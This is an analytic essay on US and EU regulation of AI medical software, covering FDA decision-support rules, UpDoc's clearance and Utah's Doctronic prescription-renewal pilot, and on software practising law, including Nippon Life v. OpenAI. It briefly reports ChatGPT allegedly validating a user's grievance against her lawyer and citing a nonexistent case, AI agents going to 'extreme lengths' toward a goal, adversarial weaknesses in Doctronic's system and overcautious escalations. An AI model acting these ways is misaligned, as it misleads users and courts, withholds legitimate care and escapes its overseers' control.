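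The independent review requirement is the hardest for a maker to satisfy. The FDA recommends that makers tell the professional which data the software uses, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and whether anything is missing from the patient's record. The FDA gives two examples of software that ranks treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The software for cancer drugs qualifies for the exclusion because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The software for depression does neither, so it is a device.

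A language model can imitate the cancer example by quoting a guideline and showing how each fact about the patient fits it. The doctor can check the quotation but may not learn why the model ranked one diagnosis above another, and the model's explanation may not be accurate. The FDA requires that doctors have enough information to reach their own judgment, but not that they understand the model's internal workings. A chatbot that shows its sources could plausibly meet that standard, while one that gives only a confident answer probably could not.

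Doctors also need time to review a recommendation. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails this criterion, partly because people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions (automation bias). An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only written records and alerts only doctors.

Congress also kept two ways for the FDA to regulate otherwise excluded software. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the riskiest devices. And the Secretary of Health and Human Services can end the exclusion for a particular function by finding, after notice and public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

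### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its revised decision-support guidance on the same day as the wellness policy, without asking for public comment. It reissued the document on January 29 with a minor correction. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The biggest change concerns software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. Covington points out that this made little sense when only one option was medically appropriate, because developers seemed to need a list anyway. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules in such cases, provided the software meets all the other criteria. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can withdraw the policy without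 going to Congress.

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours, or adds genetic data with no established relevance |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
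| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a serious gap for a chatbot. Another of the FDA's examples is software that usually lists several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Whether the alternatives are improbable depends on the patient, so the developer has to predict how the software will behave with patients it has never encountered. If the model wrongly dismisses the alternatives, it will give the doctor a single answer when a list was most needed.

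Lawyers disagreed about whether the changes amounted to deregulation. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* called them a significant shift and noted that on January 7 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Gonzalez and Newberger saw a push towards deregulation and asked whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can mislead a doctor. Covington denied any fundamental shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) described the changes as incremental.

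Covington is right about the legal interpretation. The FDA still says that a specific diagnosis or directive fails the statutory test, and it kept its restrictions on images, urgent decisions and patient-facing tools. But a company that wants to sell doctors a heart-risk calculator cares mainly about whether the product needs FDA review, and now it may not. STAT's opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA approval could now reach clinics without it. In practice, this was deregulation for software aimed at doctors. It leaves the doctor and the doctor's licensing board as the main check on the software's advice.

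The guidance settles much less about AI than Makary's announcement suggested. It mentions AI only in passing, and Covington found nothing in it about prescription renewals written by AI or about how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

### Routes to market and changes after clearance

A company needs the FDA's authorization before selling software that is a device, unless an exemption or enforcement policy excuses it. The most common route is the 510(k) notification, in which the company compares its product with an older device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ, but not in a way that raises different questions about safety or effectiveness.

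If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low to moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then reviews evidence about the product itself and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with its own rules. Other companies can then use the product as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

A 510(k) is usually cheaper and faster than a De Novo request, so companies have a reason to make new software resemble old software. That is easier for a program with one job than for a chatbot that will discuss any disease. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advises developers who want to avoid De Novo to choose one narrow function. The language model can then handle the conversation while conventional code makes the clinical decision.

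AI developers may replace their models several times a year, and many changes require a new submission to the FDA. A company can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. But a major change in intended use still requires a new notification, so a company can't use a plan to turn a dose calculator into a general medical adviser.

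### One chatbot, four intended uses

Suppose a company sells the same language model in four versions. The first is a drug reference for doctors. A doctor asks whether a patient on lisinopril can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot gives the warning from the FDA-approved label with a link to it. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a program that lists known interactions between drugs the user enters. This version should qualify for the exclusion as long as the label is current. If the model answered from memory and cited nothing, the doctor could not review the basis for the answer, and the company's claim to the exclusion would be much weaker.

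A chatbot that gives doctors diagnostic advice based on the symptoms, vital signs and blood results they enter can fall outside the device definition if it returns a ranked list of diagnoses and explains the evidence for each. If it returns only one diagnosis, it is a device, but the FDA will not enforce its device requirements when the alternatives are highly improbable. Letting doctors upload a heart tracing would bring that function under FDA oversight. Marketing the chatbot for emergencies would also bring it under oversight.

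If the company then offers the diagnostic adviser directly to patients, the software is a device because no health care professional receives the recommendation. This is true even if the model, the question and the answer are identical. The company would need FDA authorization unless another of the agency's policies excused it. It would probably have to seek a De Novo classification, because there is no obvious predicate for a chatbot that diagnoses whatever a patient describes.

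The last version is a general-purpose assistant whose terms of use say that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Patients ask it the same questions anyway. The four criteria don't help here because they only matter once the software has a medical purpose, which the company denies. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are not currently within the FDA's purview. A sensible argument for this is that a search engine's owner also knows that people look up their symptoms, and if that knowledge were enough, the FDA would have to regulate search engines and perhaps encyclopedias.

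The argument gets weaker as the product becomes more medical. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to what users upload, and said it was not a tool for diagnosis. An article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, objects that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to avoid FDA regulation. The rule on intended use supports that objection, since a product's design and circumstances count as well as the manufacturer's words. A disclaimer is harder to believe for a product with "Health" in its name that invites people to share personal medical information than for an assistant that also writes poems and plans holidays. The FDA could probably argue that such a product is a device, but it would have to choose to bring a case.

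### UpDoc's clearance

On June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA clearance for medical software with a patient-facing large language model. Adults with type 2 diabetes talk to the app by voice or text, and it tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes something much narrower than a doctor's job.

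UpDoc requires a prescription. Before a patient uses it, a health care provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The provider also gives instructions for glucose that goes too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses, and the software applies the provider's rule. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

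The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared it on December 23, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. It classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally for devices that predict lung function. The predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's summary lists no clinical studies. UpDoc instead supplied software tests, a risk analysis and studies showing that patients and providers could use the product safely. Innolitics identifies an earlier Stanford randomized trial of insulin management by voice-based AI as the product's clinical origin, but the FDA's summary does not rely on that trial.

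This evidence makes sense for a calculator, because testers can check that a fixed algorithm always produces the right dose from the same inputs. It is less useful for judging the conversation that supplies those inputs. Innolitics argues that the main danger is that the model will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place, rather than invent a dose. The algorithm would then calculate correctly from wrong or incomplete information. For example, the app might record 150 when a patient says "one fifteen", or miss a warning sign of low blood sugar when the patient mentions feeling shaky.

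UpDoc's change control plan has the same emphasis. The company may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, new brands of insulin, connections to other glucose monitors and some new dosing features. Every change has to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass all the tests, and data imported from other sources must match manually entered values exactly. None of the five categories of change in the decision summary mentions replacing the language model. Innolitics adds that the public record does not identify the model or its version, so outsiders can't tell how much the part that talks to patients could change.

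The FDA may not consider UpDoc a generative AI device. The decision summary refers to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but never mentions a language model. Some months after UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. Innolitics suggested that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public, while Steptoe treats it as the December one. The announcement and the spokesperson's statement may both be true if the FDA regards the dose calculator as the device and the language model as a way of entering data. On that reading, UpDoc is the first cleared product in which a language model talks to patients, but its clearance does not show that the FDA will accept a language model's medical judgment.

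The clearance also leaves decisions about the treatment and its limits to the licensed provider, and the law firm McGuireWoods warns that state rules on the practice of medicine still apply. Doctronic's fully automated renewals in Utah would give the software more autonomy, because no doctor would set a plan for it to follow.

Some generative AI is reaching patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on how it should evaluate generative AI devices.

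### How the European Union differs

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a device also depends on the purpose its maker intends, but the evidence of that purpose comes mainly from the maker's own documents: the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A disclaimer may therefore matter more than in the United States, where design and circumstances also count, but it won't keep software from being a device if the company advertises that it provides a diagnosis.

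EU law is stricter than US law on software that advises doctors, because it has no general exclusion for advice that a professional can review. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a program was a medical device because it checked a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. It was a device even though a doctor made the final decision. The FDA lists very similar software among its examples of products that are not devices.

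Under the EU regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For devices in Class IIa or above, an independent certification organization, called a notified body, must assess the maker before the device goes on sale. A diagnostic chatbot for doctors would therefore normally need outside certification in Europe, even though it might avoid FDA review.

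The EU's AI Act also treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. The maker of such a device must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2027, but in 2026 EU legislators postponed them to August 2, 2028. They also moved the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so companies still can't sell uncertified diagnostic chatbots.

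## Utah's AI prescription renewals: practice or device?

Doctronic's software asks patients about their health and decides whether they should keep taking a drug. Utah could treat that as practising medicine without a licence, and the FDA could treat the software as an unauthorized medical device. Utah promised in writing not to enforce its licensing rules, and as of July 2026 the FDA had not said publicly whether its own rules applied.

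### The power to waive rules

In 2024 the Utah legislature passed SB 149, which created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company in any industry can test an AI product, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the officials involved at the Utah Department of Commerce. In return, the company submits a safety plan and the state collects data for the legislature.

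Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the programme is for products that lack a "good regulatory pathway" under Utah law. The law may be unclear, or it may forbid a product that the company argues legislators probably never meant to block.

Officials and the company signed the Doctronic agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, and announced it on January 6, 2026. It lasts twelve months and can be extended once, for up to twelve more. The office can end it at any time for any reason. The agreement treats the software as a telehealth provider for most purposes, but excuses it from a provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic did promise to log every decision.

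The waiver covers only the state rules it names. The agreement still requires Doctronic to follow federal law and obtain any permits it needs from federal agencies. Utah therefore never claimed to have settled whether the software needs FDA authorization.

### Which drugs, and how much review

The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin E. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, records the removal of one drug, which would explain why Fierce Healthcare counts 191. That drug was probably flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats. Perrone reports that the state removed several drugs, but clinical reviewers may have rejected some of those before the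 launch.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, states that the list excludes injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not remove every drug for which laboratory tests matter. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to it. The memo proposes that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill and a doctor's visit at about day 90.

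Surescripts, the database that Doctronic checks, shows only what pharmacies have dispensed. A full medical record might also show a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention. The office considered requiring access to full records but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free telehealth visit. It was concerned about excluding people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

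The office also pointed out that doctors often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But it conceded that this comparison is not a complete defence. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals are for.

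The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Some news reports describe the phases differently from the signed agreement, which is the better authority. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) counts the first 250 prescriptions in each drug category, rather than the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. The state's April letter, like the agreement, describes phase two as review soon after the software issues the prescription.

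The state requires both 250 patients and evidence of consistent safety before phase one can end. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

### What the early results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overcautious.

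At these percentages, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first doctor approved about 655 of the 720 and questioned about 65. Without a doctor's review, the software would have sent those 65 to a pharmacy. About 87 of the 280 escalated requests could have been renewed without escalation.

The state also reported a higher figure, with at least one of two doctors agreeing with the software in 97% of recommended renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cited this figure in calling the results "very reasonable." But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, not the 655 approved renewals, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even by this generous measure, neither doctor supported about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests.

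At the launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's data showed its prescription recommendations matching doctors' more than 99% of the time. The number appears to come from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which did not test prescription renewals. The study found that treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

The doctors who reviewed the pilot's cases worked with Doctronic, which hopes to expand the service. They judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it left out a question it should have asked. They may also have deferred to its recommendation.

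Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the software would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Even if none of those renewals had seriously hurt anyone, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 60, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

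In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) criticized the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started such an evaluation. The results so far reasonably support continuing the pilot with a doctor checking every renewal, but they are weak evidence for removing that check.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Perrone dates the letter to March, when Boyd discussed the pilot at a board meeting. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and said that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals first. In its proposal, Doctronic had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results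 with it.

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Division of Professional Licensing, refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also described the board, which had no veto, as advisory and suggested that its letter had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

The officials had a good reason not to suspend the pilot while doctors were approving every prescription, but that reason no longer applies after phase one. Their account of the medical review doesn't explain why they left out the board. The state has since formed a working group with the board and asked for its help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

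Physicians' groups objected especially to the next phases. The American Medical Association warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The college argued that the software's agreement with doctors does not establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether it misses important problems or wrongly denies refills.

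A coalition of 11 organizations took a stricter position in Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*. They want a licensed clinician to meaningfully review every patient's circumstances and state technology offices to defer to licensing boards on medical practice. The coalition's first principle rules out autonomous renewal however well the software performs, so even a good trial, which could satisfy the American College of Physicians, could not satisfy the coalition.

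### "The practice of medicine"

Doctronic argues that its software practises medicine, which states regulate, and is therefore exempt from FDA authority. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the waiver law, uses the slogan "doctor, not device" for the approach, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

The company's view of the nature of the work is well supported. The medical board also regards renewal as a task for licensed practitioners, and the state's AI office concluded in its May memo that Doctronic is functionally "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure" for doctors.

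But work can be the practice of medicine and still involve a medical device. A radiologist who reads a CT scan is practising medicine, and the FDA has long regulated software that reads CT scans. If doing a doctor's job exempted software from FDA regulation, the programs that replaced doctors most completely would get the least federal review.

Whether the software is a device depends on its intended use. In its proposal, Doctronic promised an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", with checks for side effects, drug interactions and changes in the patient's condition. This is strong evidence of a medical purpose. Deciding whether a new symptom makes a drug unsafe is more than administrative work, even though Doctronic also called renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", which might suggest that the exclusion for administrative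 software applies.

Section 396, the federal protection for practitioners who use lawfully marketed devices, gives Doctronic little help either. Utah's waiver did not make the software a licensed practitioner. Doctronic could point to the licensed doctor named on each renewal, but in later phases that doctor may not see the case before the patient gets the drug. Even if the named doctor counted as the practitioner, the software would have to be lawfully marketed.

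Doctronic's position was made more awkward by its terms of service, in which it denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship while claiming an exemption from FDA rules because it practised medicine. In May the AI office proposed deleting that denial for prescription renewals, along with a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice.

The company has a better argument for phase one, that the software is clinical decision support. As long as a doctor reviews every renewal first, the software arguably gives a professional a recommendation and the patient's answers that support it. The argument could still fail because the software also deals directly with patients. It becomes much weaker in phase two, when the prescription reaches the pharmacy before a doctor reviews it. The pharmacist is also a licensed professional, and Doctronic marks its renewals as AI-generated, but the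 pharmacist receives an order to fill and may not see the evidence behind it.

The FDA can therefore treat software as a device while state law treats its use as the practice of medicine. Utah decides who may renew a prescription, but a state waiver does not authorize a company to sell a device that does it. That decision belongs to the FDA, whose clearance would not give the software a medical licence. Utah's AI office appears to recognize this division, since one of the long-term models in its slides would have the FDA evaluate a system's training while the state monitored a "digital residency" and enforced the rules afterwards.

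### The FDA's position

In February, STAT reporter Aguilar (2026) wrote in *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?* that Doctronic might be planning to market a medical device without authorization. Aguilar spoke to more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts, and found the question much less clear-cut than the company suggested. Bressman went further in April, arguing that the software meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance.

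Bressman also noted a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs with state approval, and took it as a sign that the law is unsettled. A pending bill is only weak evidence of what current law means, since legislators sometimes propose changes just to remove doubt. But if passed, the bill would give Doctronic a much clearer legal basis than the argument it uses now.

When Perrone asked about AI chatbots, the FDA's spokesperson said the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. That statement leaves open whether Doctronic's software is a device. If it is, the company could face penalties for misbranding, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. But "nothing will happen" unless the FDA acts, according to an article quoted by Public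 Citizen (2026).

### The other pilots

Utah has also approved a pilot with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that employs licensed clinicians and uses AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the software renews non-controlled drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression, for stable patients. Signs of mania, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or pregnancy trigger immediate review by a clinician.

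Legion's pilot has phases similar to Doctronic's, but they are based on the number of requests rather than patients. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests before completion and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly random checks. The state's description of the pilot does not give its current phase. If Legion's clinicians already treat the patients whose drugs it renews, Legion can more plausibly claim a practitioner–patient relationship than Doctronic can. It would still need to show that its software was lawfully on the market.

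*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah's pilots also included Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. It is unclear which phase Nolla and August have reached, or whether the state extended Doctronic's agreement, which was due to expire late that month.

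## When software is said to practise law

Doctronic may need permission from both Utah and the FDA to renew prescriptions. No agency like the FDA regulates chatbots that draft lawsuits, so the main legal obstacle for a company offering one is the rule against practising law without a licence. American courts have applied that rule to software since the 1990s. Their decisions depend largely on how closely a program tailors its answers to one customer's facts, and a modern chatbot can tailor its answers this way for almost anyone.

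### Who defines the practice of law

In most states the supreme court has final authority over what counts as practising law, because judges regard control over the legal profession as part of their constitutional power. Legislatures also pass statutes on the subject and sometimes compete with the courts. Texas has a statutory definition, but the state supreme court appoints the committee that enforces it. A 1999 Texas bill would have denied the courts the power to decide that self-help legal materials amount to legal practice, according to *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), a House Research Organization briefing for legislators.

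Definitions of legal practice are broad. Under the Illinois Attorney Act, no "person" may practise law without a licence from the state's supreme court, which also defines what practising means. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes the court's definition, which covers preparing court papers, managing cases, drafting legal instruments of all kinds and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. People may still represent themselves without a licence.

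States once had much looser rules on who could practise law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Later in the century, corporations began doing legal work without lawyers, and they were much stronger competitors to attorneys than the occasional unlicensed advocate. Lawyers had a commercial interest in a broad definition of legal practice, like the North Carolina dentists who objected to teeth whitening in malls. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917.

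### Information or advice

In most states a publisher can sell a book about bankruptcy, but someone who isn't a lawyer can't tell a particular debtor which property to protect, because that is advice fitted to the debtor's facts rather than general legal information. *In re Reynoso* (Fletcher, 2007), a federal appeals court opinion, explains how California courts draw the line. Typing a customer's answers into a form is clerical work, and impersonal instructions, like those in a detailed manual, may also be allowed. Choosing the right document or legal claim for the customer is practising law.

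Texas has been stricter. The House Research Organization cites a 1992 appeals court ruling that a non-lawyer had practised law by writing a manual on wills.

*Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School blog post by the lawyer Eran Kahana, describes a borderline case. A buyer asks a phone's voice assistant whether the warranty on a used car is reasonable. The assistant compares it with the terms of thirteen other dealers and answers that the buyer won't find a better deal in the region. Kahana would tolerate that answer, partly because nobody hires a lawyer to compare car warranties. In his view, software starts to practise law when it gives a "tailored legal conclusion" about a specific user's situation.

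The distinction between general legal information and advice on a particular case worked fairly well for books, because a book can't ask its reader questions. A chatbot can explain how long tenants usually have to answer an eviction suit, then read one tenant's notice, spot that the landlord delivered it improperly and draft a defence. The defence is what the tenant needs most and the part most likely to be unauthorized practice.

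### From will-writing software to LegalZoom

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that offered wills, agreements and other forms, with instructions for completing them. The Harvard law professor Arthur Miller guided users through the steps on screen. The Texas enforcement committee sued the company. Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* describes the committee as six attorneys and three lay citizens. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was practising law, and banned the program from the state.

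The legislature undid the ban within months. Supporters of an exemption argued that banning self-help materials violated free speech and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about them. Opponents replied that people harmed by an incompetent lawyer could turn to the courts or the State Bar, while people harmed by a computer program had no such remedy. The opponents had the stronger argument. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that will-writing software is safe, because a mistake may be discovered only after the customer has died.

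According to the Fifth Circuit's *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), the new Texas law excludes software from the practice of law if the software states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The appeals court therefore lifted the ban on the software. It did not consider the quality of the wills the software produced, and the statute did not require it to.

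Other states kept the older rule. In 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine, a website owned by a man who was not an attorney. The site described itself as an "expert system" that "knows the law". Reynoso typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms, including a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that nobody had given him legal advice. The software also chose his exemptions, the legal provisions that let a debtor keep certain property, and inserted their section numbers, which Reynoso testified he had not entered himself.

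The official overseeing the bankruptcy noticed errors in the forms and learned their source. In 2007 the appeals court upheld fines, refunds to customers and an injunction against the owner. Judge Fletcher relied on several facts together. The site claimed legal expertise, and the software selected exemptions, decided where information belonged and supplied citations. Prism Legal's *Court Applies UPL to Online Legal Service* argues that such bad facts make the case easy to limit. The false declaration and the advertising do support that argument, but many legal programs choose a provision for the customer, and the court treated that choice as legal judgment even though no human made it at the time.

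LegalZoom, a much larger company, sold documents online with more caution. Customers answered a questionnaire, software assembled a will or other document from their answers, and employees checked it for completeness and spelling. Missouri customers sued to recover what they had paid. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge let most of the case proceed. A company could lawfully sell a blank form with instructions, but LegalZoom took the customer's answers and delivered a finished document, much as a lawyer would after an interview. The judge reasoned that a computer could not have done this unless a human had programmed it with principles drawn from Missouri law. LegalZoom settled and continued to sell documents in the state.

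The courts in *Reynoso* and *Janson* attributed the software's work to the people who had built legal rules into it. That reasoning fits a language model less well, because the model learned to produce legal text from a large body of writing, and its developer may never have written a rule about wills or bankruptcy. If a court relied on that difference, a company would be practising law if it hired lawyers to design a careful questionnaire but not if it left the advice to a general model, which would be a perverse result for a rule against incompetent advice.

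### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for the logistics company Nippon Express, whose disability insurance came from Nippon Life. The insurer paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from 2019 until November 2021. Dela Torre sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims about the policy in exchange for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

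A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement because it might rest on errors or missing documents. He replied that it contained no such errors and that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, arguing that counsel had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms.

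The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts 30 further filings in the first case and 58 in the second, though at least one document appears on two of its lists. It attributes all of them to ChatGPT. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a federal decision that does not exist. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so a layperson who searched for the name might have wrongly concluded that the citation was real.

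In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, for $300,000 in legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asked the court to forbid OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. The complaint makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, intentionally induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped her use the courts to harass the insurer.
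- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers without a licence.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the chatbot is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI called the chatbot a research aid that improves access to justice, and noted that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were proper. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

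The argument that ChatGPT is not a person is flawed because the defendant is OpenAI, and it would be flawed for the same reason in Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie", where the defendant is also the company. *Reynoso* also counts against it, although a federal court in Illinois does not have to follow a California-based ruling. Kalish points out that Nippon Life could have used the 1917 statute on corporations, which fits OpenAI more obviously, but did not.

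OpenAI's description of the technology also fits poorly with its praise for it, because a program with no legal skill would do little for access to justice. Nippon Life has cited OpenAI's account of a security incident in which its models went to "extreme lengths" to achieve a goal. That account may embarrass OpenAI, but how AI agents behaved during a hack is poor evidence of what OpenAI intended when Dela Torre asked about her settlement.

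**Was it advice?** Kalish thinks a friend who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would plainly have broken the rule. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar view, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own circumstances and helped draft her filings. Both are probably right, but ChatGPT's answer about gaslighting is weaker evidence than it first appears. Stanford Law School's post says that ChatGPT told her the lawyer's advice was wrong. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT said the lawyer's reply had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility, which is closer to emotional advice. Applying a federal rule of procedure to her signature page was much more clearly legal work.

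The same post and the National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) also date a change in OpenAI's usage policies to October 2024. Nippon Life's complaint dates it to October 29, 2025, and says that the terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice before then. If the change came in 2024, Dela Torre used ChatGPT for something OpenAI had prohibited, but if it came in 2025, most of the events had already happened.

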